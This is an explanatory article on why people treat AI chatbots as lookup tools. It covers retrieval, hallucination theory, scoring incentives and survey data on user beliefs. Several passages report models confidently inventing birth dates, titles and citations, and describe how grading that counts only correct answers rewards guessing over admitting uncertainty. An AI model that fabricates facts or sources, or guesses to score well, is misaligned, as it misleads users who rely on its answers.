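# Using AI chatbots as search engines or encyclopedias: what people assume and how it exposes them to false answers

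## How search engines, encyclopedias and chatbots answer a question

An AI chatbot is a program that replies to questions in ordinary prose. ChatGPT (made by OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic), Gemini (Google) and Copilot (Microsoft) are among the best known. Each runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that is trained on a large body of text and writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. People use chatbots to draft letters and write code, and also to find things out, which they once did mostly with search engines and encyclopedias. All of these tools can return the same sentence to the same question, but they produce it in different ways, and the differences matter most when the answer is missing.

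### One question, four systems

Someone might ask for the birth date of a minor historical figure, such as a provincial botanist who died in the 1830s and left a few letters and one line in a parish register.

A search engine does most of its work before anyone asks a question. Google's guide for website owners describes three stages. First, programs called crawlers follow links from page to page and download what they find. Other software then analyses the text and stores it in an index, a database that Google says covers hundreds of billions of pages and other items. Finally, when someone types the botanist's name and "born", the engine finds matching pages in the index, ranks them by hundreds of factors and shows a list of links. The searcher opens a page or two and judges whether the county history society is more reliable than a genealogy site that may have copied somebody's guess.

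The index has gaps. Google doesn't promise to crawl or index any given page, and a parish register that nobody has put online can't be indexed at all. The searcher then gets an empty results page or, more often, near matches, such as other people with the same surname or a garden named after the botanist. This is irritating, but the searcher can see that the date isn't there.

An encyclopedia stores the answer itself. Somebody wrote the botanist's entry, others may have edited it, and on Wikipedia a footnote should cite the book or register that gives the date. A reader can follow the footnote, or open the edit history to see who added the date and when. Wikipedia has errors, some of them years old, but every reader sees the same error and most can correct it. If no editor has written about the botanist, there is no article. If an editor wrote the article but couldn't find the date, the opening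 line leaves it out or gives an estimate such as "c. 1770".

An LLM can answer from memory, using its parameters (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) without consulting any document. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of words, and an LLM generates its answer from these probabilities. Software places the user's question after a block of standing instructions. The model then computes how likely each token (a word or a fragment of one) in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks a token, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The reply grows from "He was born on" to "He was born on 14" to "He was born on 14 March".

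This works very well for Charles Darwin, because training text repeats his birth date so often that the correct tokens get nearly all of the probability. The botanist's date may have appeared once or never, but the model still assigns probabilities to possible continuations. English text almost always continues "He was born on" with a date, and some dates will score higher than others whether or not any of them is right. The procedure has no equivalent of a search engine's empty results page. A model can write "I don't know", and developers train models to decline in this way, which researchers call abstention. But that sentence is also a possible continuation, and it appears only if the model gives it enough probability compared with the alternatives.

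Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of their lead author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. The researchers also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year. None of the models searched the web.

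In these anecdotes about models from May 2025, the models gave specific false dates in the requested format, with nothing to distinguish them from true ones. The anecdotes don't show how often this happens now. A false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucinations to training and testing that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

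The user has almost nothing to inspect, because there is no source page for the date. Asking again in a fresh conversation would have exposed the three birthdays, but it can't catch a wrong answer that the chatbot gives every time.

### A chatbot that searches first

In retrieval, software fetches documents, usually web pages, and adds them to the model's prompt. The model still writes by predicting one token at a time, but a page giving the botanist's date makes the correct tokens far more probable.

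Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a manual page for programmers, contains a complete example in which a model looks up the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon. The model first writes that it will search, then produces the query "claude shannon birth date". The search returns a Wikipedia article, with its title, address and date of last update. The model then writes that Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan, and attaches a citation that holds up to 150 characters of the article's text.

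The text quoted in that citation includes the dates of Shannon's birth and death, then breaks off in a list of his professions, before any mention of Petoskey. A reader can therefore check the date from the citation alone but has to open the article to check the town. Provenance means where a statement comes from and whether a reader can trace it. A single link can give one half of a sentence good provenance and the other half much weaker provenance.

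Chatbots also search with queries that the user didn't write and often doesn't see. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that the chatbot typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries. A biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8 might set off a search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", then a narrower one for a particular compound at a conference. Google calls its version "query fan-out". Its advice to website owners gives the example of a question about a lawn full of weeds, which the model might expand into separate searches for herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026) reports a Google executive's statement that one request can set off tens, hundreds or even thousands of searches. Microsoft is more open than most about the queries its chatbot uses. It says Copilot's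 Sources button shows the exact query sent to Bing.

If the web holds nothing on the botanist, a search may find no matches. Anthropic's tool then returns an empty list, which the model uses as input for its reply. The model should report that the search found nothing, but it could instead supply a date from memory, or take one from a page about a namesake and include a working link to that page. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) uses the term "data voids" for searches on which the web has little good material, and describes changes that make an AI-written answer less likely to appear on them. For its conversational product, then on trial, Google planned to show ordinary web results when it lacked confidence in the generated answer, so that users could more easily see when a search had failed. The same document acknowledges that the system may misread a web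 page and may confidently present something inaccurate, though Google estimated, before the general release, that the latter would be rare.

### How the products converged

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it could not look anything up on the web. It answered every factual question from what it had learned in training, on text that largely ended in 2021. People who formed their idea of chatbots that winter based it on this version.

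In February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, Microsoft launched Bing Chat, later renamed Copilot, which combined an OpenAI model with the Bing search engine and put numbered links in its replies. OpenAI gave some paying users a browsing feature the same year and launched a full search product in October 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* describes a button below the response that opens a sidebar of references. Anthropic added web search to Claude in March 2025, and its *Claude can now search the web* (2025) records that the feature was available on every plan worldwide by the end of May.

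Google did the reverse, adding a model to a search engine. It had long shown featured snippets, boxes that quote a short answer from a single web page. On May 14, 2024, it began rolling out AI Overviews to users in the United States. These are model-written summaries that appear above the links and, according to TechTarget, combine material from several sources. A featured snippet is a quotation, so the idea of looking up an answer fits it fairly well. That idea fits an AI Overview less well because the text is newly written, even though it appears in much the same place on the page.

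In March 2025 Google still described AI Overviews as a different experience from talking to an LLM-based chatbot. That month it also began testing AI Mode, a part of Google Search that answers in prose and takes follow-up questions. By May 2026 the separation had mostly gone. Google's *A new era for AI Search* announced that users could ask a follow-up question in an AI Overview and continue in AI Mode, which by then had more than a billion monthly users, a count that includes people who used it only once in the month. Rijo puts daily users at more than 75 million in February 2026. In August some desktop searches began to open with the AI Overview fully expanded and an "Ask anything" box beneath it (Kerns, 2026, *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode*). In late November Google changed the AI Mode button on its home page so that it switches the search box between the two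 products (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search AI Mode Toggle Seems Pivot Like*).

The model that writes the answers also changes, often with little notice to readers. AI Mode started on a version of Gemini 2.0 and used several later models before Google made Gemini 4 Hydrogen the default in November 2026 (Southern, 2026, *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*). That model now also handles the hardest questions in AI Overviews.

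### When today's chatbots search

Most chatbots can now search the web, but they don't always do so. According to OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, search tools are on by default for all models, and ChatGPT may search automatically when a question "would benefit from current information". Otherwise, it answers from what it learned in training.

According to Anthropic's manual, Claude searches when a request depends on information that is current, changing or outside its training data, such as news, prices or company facts that may have changed. It answers without searching when the request draws on "stable knowledge", such as established facts.

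The botanist's birth date doesn't fit this scheme well. It hasn't changed in two and a half centuries, so there is no need to search for more current information. The date may well be missing from the training data, which is a reason to search, but the user can't tell whether it is, and the three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave suggest that a model's output is a poor guide too. Anthropic's own example also fits poorly, because the model searches for Shannon's birth date even though it is stable and well documented. Programmers can also steer Claude towards searching more or less readily, so two products built on the same model may treat the same question differently.

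Google Search is a partial exception, because AI Overviews and AI Mode build their answers on retrieved pages by design. Rijo, though, describes the model as working from retrieved material "rather than from parametric memory alone", which leaves some role for memory. Users can't switch AI Overviews off, but Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* directs people who want only links to a "Web" filter they can select after each search.

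Users can tell whether a chatbot searched the web for an answer mostly by looking for links. OpenAI advises checking whether the search icon is active or the response cites web sources. Anthropic's *Enabling and using web search* mentions an indicator that appears while Claude is searching, and citations afterwards. Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps* explains that if an answer has no Sources button, the app provided no links for it. Asking the chatbot is unreliable. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* warns that Gemini can misdescribe how it works, including how it cites sources. Even when an answer has links, OpenAI cautions that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises users to open them.

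### What the user has in mind

Few people read help pages before asking a question. Their questions, and what they believe of the answers, depend on a mental model, which is a working idea of how a system produces its results. One such model is the lookup picture, the belief that a chatbot answers by finding a stored fact, as a search engine or encyclopedia would. Someone who thinks a chatbot keeps a file on the botanist will assume "14 March 1771" came from that file, and will expect no answer if the file is blank. The lookup picture was plainly wrong about ChatGPT in 2022. It is roughly half right about a chatbot that has just fetched the county history society's page, and the same person may get answers with and without a fetched page in one conversation.

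The worry is that the lookup picture leads to overreliance, which means accepting a system's answer when it is wrong, as when a family historian copies an invented birth date into a published family tree. Sadeddine and colleagues list overreliance first among the problems for users, shortly after remarking that the public has adopted these tools enthusiastically, often without knowing much about their flaws. That lack of knowledge may not be what causes the overreliance. People who understand token prediction can still be in too much of a hurry to check an answer, while some who think a chatbot looks up stored answers may check everything out of habit. Separate evidence is therefore needed to show that people hold the lookup picture and that holding it makes them accept false answers they would otherwise have questioned.

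## Theoretical arguments for and against treating a model as a store of facts

Three years before ChatGPT appeared, *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) made a serious case for something close to treating a model as a store of facts. The paper, by researchers at Facebook's AI laboratory and University College London, asked whether a language model could replace a knowledge base, a database that holds facts as triples such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). Filling such a database from text takes a chain of programs that find names, work out what they refer to and extract the relations between them, and mistakes build up along the way. A language model doesn't need this chain because it trains on raw text, and anyone can query it with a fill-in-the-blank sentence.

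The researchers wrote some 50,000 facts as sentences with one word missing ("Dante was born in ___"). They counted a model as knowing a fact if it ranked the right word first among about 21,000 candidates. The best performer was BERT-large, which had 340 million parameters (small by today's standards) and was trained on books and English Wikipedia. Using only those parameters, it got 74.5% right on one-to-one relations such as capital cities. Across a larger set of 41 relations it got 32.3%, almost level with the 33.8% of a conventional extraction system that was given the relevant sentences and generous help with matching names.

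On birth dates BERT-large got 1.4%. A program that gave the same answer every time could have got 1.9%.

BERT did hold facts in some sense, but very unevenly, and it failed differently from a database. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, its five most likely words were all Italian cities, with Rome first and Florence, the right answer, practically tied with it. A database with no entry for Conti would have returned nothing. BERT's wrong answers were generally of the right type, which makes such answers hard to spot. Petroni and colleagues also warn that some of the right answers may reflect only which words tend to occur together.

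Scores also depended on wording. Petroni and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound for this reason, and point out that a database query also fails if someone asks for "is-working-for" when the relation is stored as "works-for". *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) describes later work that raised BERT's scores considerably by trying varied phrasings, which is good evidence that the first test missed some of what the model had learned. This gives little support to the comparison with a database, though, because someone who misnames a relation in a database gets no result and knows to try again, while a badly worded question to a model may return the wrong city.

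### Why one-off facts go wrong

Current models do far better than BERT on questions of this kind, but a later theory predicts the pattern in BERT's scores, which were good on capitals and very poor on birth dates. Kalai and colleagues, who collected the three wrong birthdays from DeepSeek-V3, tried to prove that such errors follow from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

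In their proof, Kalai and colleagues consider the easier task of labeling a statement valid or erroneous rather than writing one. Any language model can do this by labeling a statement valid if the probability it gives that statement is above some cut-off. They show that if the labels are often wrong, the model must also write many errors.

To state this exactly, let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible but false ones. Half the statements in the labelling test are valid ones from the training distribution, the other half are errors picked at random, and the cut-off is 1/|E|, one divided by the number of possible errors. Then

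error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in labelling) − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, in a narrow sense explained below.

We can check the bound with the example of the provincial botanist. If we ignore the year and leap days, there are 365 possible birthdays, of which 364 are wrong. A model that has learned nothing about him gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model labels every date an error, including the true one. It is therefore right on the false half of the test and wrong on the valid half, an error rate of one half. Doubling that rate and subtracting 1/364 (δ is zero here) gives a minimum error rate of 99.7% when the model writes a date. Counting directly gives the same rounded figure, since a model guessing evenly among 365 dates is wrong 364 times in 365.

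Calibration usually means the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A small δ in the formula is a weaker condition, because δ is only the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and the share of training text those statements make up. Pretraining tends to push δ towards zero, because if scaling those probabilities up or down would fit the text better, training should make that change. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood, but it predicts text badly and its δ is large.

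A model can learn grammar from many examples because grammar follows rules, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. For facts like birthdays, which follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's error rate is roughly at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

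Facts that appear only once in the training text matter to this argument because they indicate how much remains unseen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher's first hundred sightings include twenty species seen only once, about one in five further sightings should be of a new species. Similarly, if a large share of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, many questions will probably be about people whose birthdays are not in that text. The argument does not claim that models fail on the facts that appear once, which they may well have memorised.

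The 20% is approximate because it leaves out some correction terms. With N training examples, the bound falls by (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, plus 2/364 for birthdays, plus δ. If δ is zero, these terms total about two percentage points for a hundred million examples, which lowers the bound to 18%. For one million examples they total about twelve points, which lowers it to about 8%. For country capitals, which appear many times in training text, the bound is zero or below, so it rules nothing out.

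The theory also allows for errors on facts that appear often in the training text. Early chatbots were notorious for inventing references to books and articles, even though a real publication is usually mentioned in many places, including its author's web page and other people's reference lists. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggest that neural networks are a poor way to represent such information, less reliable than a database of titles.

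The proof assumes that the training text has no errors, that each fact has a single wording, and that the questions come from the same distribution as the training examples. None of these assumptions holds in practice, and Kalai and colleagues argue that relaxing them would produce more errors. The proof also assumes that facts are arbitrary, and relaxing that assumption may produce fewer errors, because a model can use related facts to do better than a random guess. For example, someone who died in the 1830s was probably born in the eighteenth century.

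More important for chatbot users, the bound on one-off facts applies to models fresh from pretraining, which few people ever use. Adding many honest "I don't know" examples to an error-free pretraining corpus would not remove these models' errors. But the bound doesn't apply to a model later trained to decline questions, because that training can break the calibration the bound requires. Kalai and colleagues state that hallucination is not inevitable in every system. Their counterexample is a database of questions and answers, with a calculator attached, that replies "I don't know" to everything else. People who assume a chatbot looks up its answers are imagining a system much like this one.

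Kalai and colleagues say their general analysis extends to models that search, and the inequality holds for any system that assigns probabilities to answers. But the count of one-off facts covers only the training data, so it gives no figure for a chatbot that has just fetched the county history society's page.

### Why a model guesses instead of declining

After pretraining, developers train a model further, partly to make it more truthful. This stage could teach it to say "I don't know" about the botanist, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the field's tests encourage guessing instead. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. A blind guess at a birthday, for example, earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

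Their remedy is to take points off for errors and to state the penalty in the question. The instruction tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is c, its expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

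which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right should answer, since 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. With a 60% chance it should decline, since 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. The blind guess at the botanist's birthday now has an expected score of about −2.99. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty at this threshold as 2, and the 2026 version has 3.) At t = 0.5 a wrong answer costs 1 point, and at t = 0.9 it costs 9. Some examinations for people have worked like this, including older versions of the American SAT.

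Nine of the ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, has a model grade replies on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to an unhelpful reply and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations.

Kalai and colleagues show how counting only correct answers can change the ranking of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and almost never declined. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. The older model ranks higher on accuracy alone, but if each error subtracts a point, it scores −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5. When told that only correct answers counted and that it should guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right, slightly more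 than o4-mini under the same instruction, so its lower accuracy had come from declining to answer rather than from having less factual knowledge.

They also tried a safeguard on four leading models of early 2026, all since superseded. Each model answered a question twice, compared its two answers, and declined to answer if they disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy (from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro), so a developer judged on accuracy would have a reason to leave it out. When the questions stated the penalty for errors, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty, including zero. At zero, the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of declining.

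The scoring argument is arithmetic, but the claim that leaderboards explain why products still guess needs more support than these experiments give it. They show that grading can make a safer method look worse, but they don't show that changing the grades would change what companies release. GPT-5-mini fits the claim poorly, because OpenAI released it even though it scores lower on accuracy than an older model. Three of the 2025 paper's four authors worked at OpenAI when they wrote it, and a company can reward abstention in its own training however public tests are scored.

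Adding search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing is still rewarded whenever the search finds nothing reliable. In OpenAI's summary of the work, Kalai and colleagues add that accuracy will never reach 100%, because no one could find the answers to some questions. If no one ever recorded the botanist's birthday, the best possible response is that the date is unknown.

### What a list of sources is for

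While Petroni and colleagues compared models with databases, Metzler, Tay and colleagues at Google Research compared them with search engines in *Rethinking Search* (2021). They argued that people with a question want an expert to answer it, but a search engine gives them a list of documents to read. They proposed replacing the index with a model trained on the documents, which would generate an answer instead of finding and ranking pages. The answer would combine information from many documents and support its assertions with references, as a good Wikipedia entry does. The paper carries a disclaimer that it is a research proposal and not a plan for any Google product.

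Metzler and colleagues did not think that the models of 2021 could do this. They called them dilettantes, prone to hallucinating and unable to justify a statement by pointing to a document. They argued that a model learns how words follow one another but loses the connection between the words and the document they came from, along with its author and its authority. They hoped to restore that connection inside the model.

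In a 2022 paper, *Situating Search*, Chirag Shah and Emily Bender replied that they doubted the proposed repair. In their view, a language model has learned the form of text but doesn't understand the subject or intend to communicate anything. They argued that its fluent answer therefore hides what a reader needs to judge it: who made the claim, in what context and for what purpose. A search engine's results page shows at least some of this before the reader clicks.

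Shah and Bender also object to giving people a single answer, even when it is correct. People often begin a search without knowing exactly what they want to ask. As they read, they find that they put the question badly, notice that two sources disagree, and get a sense of which sources to trust. They argue that a system that removes these steps for convenience harms people's ability to verify information, their wider information literacy, and their chances of finding something useful they weren't looking for. The family historian who compares the county history society with a genealogy site learns something about both sites as well as a date.

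ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI Mode can all give the single composed answer that Metzler and colleagues wanted, but they do it by keeping the index and giving the model fetched pages to read, which neither side had proposed. Retrieval had already helped much weaker models. *How to Query Language Models?* reports that giving BERT a relevant passage significantly improved its scores on the facts that Petroni and colleagues had tested.

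This answers part of the provenance objection. When a chatbot searches, the reader can usually open the document it found, and the answer can include facts that weren't in the model's training data. Shah and Bender's complaint that the reader has nothing to inspect still applies in full to answers from memory. But a link beside a sentence doesn't prove that the sentence came from the linked page. Sadeddine and colleagues list three ways attribution fails even in chatbots that search. The chatbot may cite a page that merely repeats the original source, credit a real source with something it doesn't contain, or invent the source. Accuracy tests give some idea of how often these failures happen.

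Retrieval has done much less to solve the problem of the single answer. Software picks the pages, and the model resolves any disagreement between them before the reader sees the answer. Readers can still compare sources by following the links under the answer, but they no longer have to compare anything to get one. How much has been lost depends on how people searched before. Shah and Bender describe searching at its best, but many people probably clicked on the first result and stopped there. Their paper is an argument about what search is for, and the claim that people learn less from composed answers needs experiments to support it.

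### When the lookup picture is true

Much of this disagreement comes from using "memory" or "knowledge" to mean different things. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, separates three kinds of memory. Parametric memory is what training left in the model's parameters, which Lin describes as a lossy and biased compression of the training text. Contextual memory is the material in the model's current input, such as the conversation so far, an attached file and any pages that software has fetched, and it lasts only while that material stays in the input. External memory is stored outside the model, in web pages, company databases, saved user profiles and logs, and it affects an answer only if software copies some of it into the input.

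Lin criticises the idea of a model as a giant lookup table mainly because it leads people to assume the model's output is copied text. The same three kinds of memory also show when it is right to think of a chatbot as looking up a fact.

| What the answer draws on | Example | Is the lookup picture true? |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters only, for a fact that training text repeats often | Charles Darwin's birth date | False about the process, though the answer is usually right |
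| Parameters only, for a rare or missing fact | The botanist's birth date | False, and likely to mislead |
| Text in the conversation | A question about a parish register that the user has pasted in | Partly true: the record is there, but the model words the answer and can misread it |
| External documents, fetched for this question | An answer written from the county history society's page | Partly true: software looked up the page, and the model wrote the sentence |
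| A stored record, shown unchanged | A quoted passage or a database entry displayed as it stands | True |

Some cases fit more than one row. Models can reproduce famous passages and boilerplate word for word from their parameters, which looks like lookup but leaves the reader no record to check. A single sentence can also mix sources, and if a citation covers only part of it, like the one for Claude Shannon's birth, the reader is left unsure where the rest came from.

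The Darwin row may explain why people keep believing that chatbots look up their answers. Someone who tests a chatbot on familiar facts will get right answers almost every time, as they would from a lookup machine, so they will have no reason to doubt that belief before they ask about the botanist.

Lin is equally critical of people who dismiss the technology. He lists "just autocomplete", "stochastic parrots", "a blurry JPEG" of the web and "bullshit generators" among the slogans that have turned into folk theories, his term for informal explanations that guide what people do. Several began as careful arguments with a limited scope. "Stochastic parrots", for example, was shorthand for a broad critique of the scale, data and social harms of language models. The claim that they stitch words together without reference to meaning was only one part of that critique. Such a phrase becomes a problem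 when people treat it as a complete account of every product that contains a language model.

"Autocomplete" accurately describes how a model writes, but it is a bad guide to what a whole system can do. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connected a language model to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44, even though all of them predicted tokens. He finds a related mistake in the policies of some academic publishers, which warn that a model trained up to a certain year will give an incomplete picture. That was a fair description of ChatGPT in 2022, but it doesn't account for a chatbot that reads current news before answering. Lin's article reports no data of its own, so it doesn't show how many people are misled by slogans or by how much. It does establish that someone can reject the idea that chatbots look up stored facts and still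 be wrong about them, for instance by ignoring a well-sourced answer because "it's only predicting words".

### The charge of bullshit

In the 2024 paper *ChatGPT is bullshit*, the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater borrow a definition of bullshit from Harry Frankfurt. Frankfurt distinguishes a liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to lead people away from it, from a bullshitter, who doesn't care whether what he says is true so long as it has the effect he wants. Hicks and his colleagues then distinguish soft bullshit, which is produced without concern for truth, from hard bullshit, which also involves trying to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to. They argue that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, because its makers designed it to produce text that looks as if a person wrote it. They think whether it is also hard bullshit depends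 on whether we can ascribe intentions to such a program.

They object to the word "hallucination" for the same reason. The word implies that a model normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it, but a model produces true and false sentences by the same process. They are right, and this is a strong short argument against the idea that a model looks up facts.

The mathematics of pretraining gives some support to the case against treating a model as a store of facts. Pretraining rewards a model for matching text, without checking whether the text is true. *Innovation* (2026) notes that in the framework that Kalai and colleagues' theorem grew out of, a "fact" is any statement that can occur in the training documents. If those documents are Wikipedia, a false sentence in Wikipedia counts as a fact, and a true sentence missing from it counts as a hallucination.

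Much of the time, text is about the world, so a model that fits it well picks up some information about what is true. Petroni and colleagues found a strong correlation between the probability BERT gave its first choice and whether that choice was right. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which show that the pretrained model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy and that further training weakened the match. These findings don't rule out that models are bullshitters in Frankfurt's sense, since a bullshitter may know the truth and still not let it affect what he says.

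A better test is whether the information affects what the model writes when errors are penalized. In the SimpleQA experiments, it partly did. All four models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, and a system with no sensitivity to its own chances of error would have no basis for choosing which questions to decline. They were still badly overconfident. When a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the two-answer safeguard and would have done better to answer "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions. The gap between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini suggests that developers can change how readily a model guesses. "Indifferent to truth" fairly describes a confident guess from memory under right-or-wrong grading, but not everything a language model can produce.

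Retrieval complicates the charge further, because an answer that closely follows a fetched page depends on the page's content, while a guess at a botanist's birthday doesn't depend on anything about the botanist. Hicks and his colleagues anticipated retrieval and argued, correctly, that connecting a model to a database makes it more likely to reproduce the database's contents but doesn't guarantee that it will. The attribution failures that Sadeddine and colleagues list are examples of models failing to do so.

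Frankfurt's idea is also hard to apply to a program, because his definition is about a speaker's attitude, and Lin advises keeping words like "belief" and "intention" for carefully specified roles in a system. A thermometer has no concern for the truth, but people sensibly rely on a good one because its reading changes with the temperature. How far to trust a chatbot's answer likewise depends on whether the answer would have been different if the facts had been different, and not on whether the chatbot is concerned with the truth. In the botanist's case, it depends on whether anyone gave the model the parish register.

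## Interviews and surveys: what people think a chatbot does

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what happens when someone asks a tool such as ChatGPT a question. Of the four answers offered, the most popular was "looking up the exact answer in a database", chosen by 45%. Another 21% thought the tool follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background writes each reply. Only 28% chose the answer that describes how a language model works, "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned".

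The institute's write-up dealt mainly with attitudes to AI, but the institute released its data, and Mishra (2026) re-analysed the answers in *How do people think AI works?*. The pollsters had weighted the sample to match the adult population and put the margin of error at 3.2 percentage points, so sampling error can't explain the database answer's lead.

The 45% figure is the most direct estimate of how many people think a chatbot looks up its answers, but it may well be too high. The four shares add up to 100%, so people apparently had to pick an answer even if they were unsure or had never thought about the question, and 42% of the sample had never used a chatbot. A database is a familiar idea and an easy guess for such people, though they weren't choosing at random, or far more than 6% of the sample would have picked the person in the background.

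The survey also had no option for a chatbot that searches the web, which all the best-known ones could do by then. Someone who had watched ChatGPT search, list its sources and summarize them would have found the database answer the closest of the four. "Looking up" partly describes what that person saw, though "the exact answer" is still wrong. The 45% who chose it therefore include both people who imagine a file of finished answers and people who have a fair idea of how retrieval works, and the data can't separate the two groups.

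Regular use of chatbots doesn't seem to help. Among regular users, 44% chose the database and 27% chose word prediction, almost the same as in the whole sample. Frequent users did better on a question about how AI learns to write. Overall, 39% knew that such systems read huge amounts of text, while a third thought programmers wrote down rules for writing and 23% thought people typed in answers to millions of questions. Anyone who believes that people typed in millions of answers has good reason to think a chatbot looks them up. A kinder explanation for the regular users' score is that they picked the database because they have seen chatbots search more often than other people have.

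### In people's own words

Interviews avoid the problem of ready-made options. For *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2024), Zhang, Yao and colleagues interviewed 19 chatbot users in 2023, nearly all of them users of ChatGPT, and asked them to draw how the system turned their message into a reply and explain the drawing. Eight described what the researchers call a "super searcher", a program that picks keywords out of the message, searches the internet or a database copied from it, and combines what it finds. Six described a single trained model that generates the reply word by word. Four had only a vague idea of messages going in and answers coming out, which the researchers label "magic". The remaining participant appears in none of the three groups.

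Zhang and colleagues also list who had a technical background, so we can count how each group was made up.

| How ChatGPT produces a reply | Technical background (9 people) | No technical background (10 people) |
|---|---|---|
| It searches, then combines the results | 1 | 7 |
| It generates the reply word by word | 6 | 0 |
| "Magic" | 2 | 2 |
| In none of these groups | 0 | 1 |

None of the ten participants without a technical background described word-by-word generation, even though three of them used a chatbot every day. This agrees with the Searchlight result for regular users. A technical background didn't guarantee the right answer either. The main illustration of the super searcher came from a technical participant, who described a system that looks for keywords, searches "their database" and then tries to put an answer together.

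Seven of the eight were wrong about the product they were using, the version of ChatGPT built on GPT-3.5, which couldn't search the web. The eighth used Bing Chat, which could, though he also assumed that people helped produce the replies. These users thought the program gathered material and composed a reply from it, rather than simply retrieving a stored answer. That picture was wrong in 2023 mainly because it was premature, and it is now a reasonable description of a chatbot that searches.

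It is hard to know how much such drawings matter outside the interview. One participant, who had called the system a black box, added "I never thought about that before." Participants may also have improvised some of the more detailed drawings because a researcher asked for them, and an improvised drawing may have little to do with how someone decides whether to believe an answer. Zhang and colleagues were studying privacy, so they didn't compare how far super searchers and other users trusted what they read.

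*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger study with a looser question. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the researchers asked roughly a thousand Americans a month for the best metaphor for how AI works, in the form "AI is like ___". They sorted most of the 11,790 valid answers into 20 groups, first with software and then by hand. Search engines and similar ways of navigating a database made up 9%, behind tools and brains at 10% each. Libraries and encyclopedias made up 5%. One participant wrote that it was as if Google "pretended to be a human", and another described a librarian who could recite every book on the shelves.

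Together these two families come to 14%, far below Searchlight's 45%, but the figures don't really conflict because the two questions are so different. Each person in the metaphor study could offer only one comparison, for AI in general rather than chatbots, and the instructions said that accuracy wasn't the point. The 14% also misses some people who think of AI as a way to look things up but expressed it in other terms. One described a computer system loaded with data that the right keyword brings up. Another compared AI to a professor "because it always has the answer", which counted as a teacher comparison.

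The search-engine share fell over the period, with a correlation with time of about −0.6, where −1 would mean a perfectly steady decline. The library share seems to have fallen too, since it changed significantly and Cheng and colleagues don't include it among the six families that grew. Comparisons to a friend or a teacher became more common, with correlations of about 0.75. These correlations measure how steadily the shares changed, not how far, and they are based on only twelve monthly samples. Still, people were oddly comparing AI to a search engine less often just as chatbots were starting to search the web. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a professor with all the answers may expect even more of it than someone who thinks of it as Google, so the decline shouldn't be taken as a sign that people understand chatbots better.

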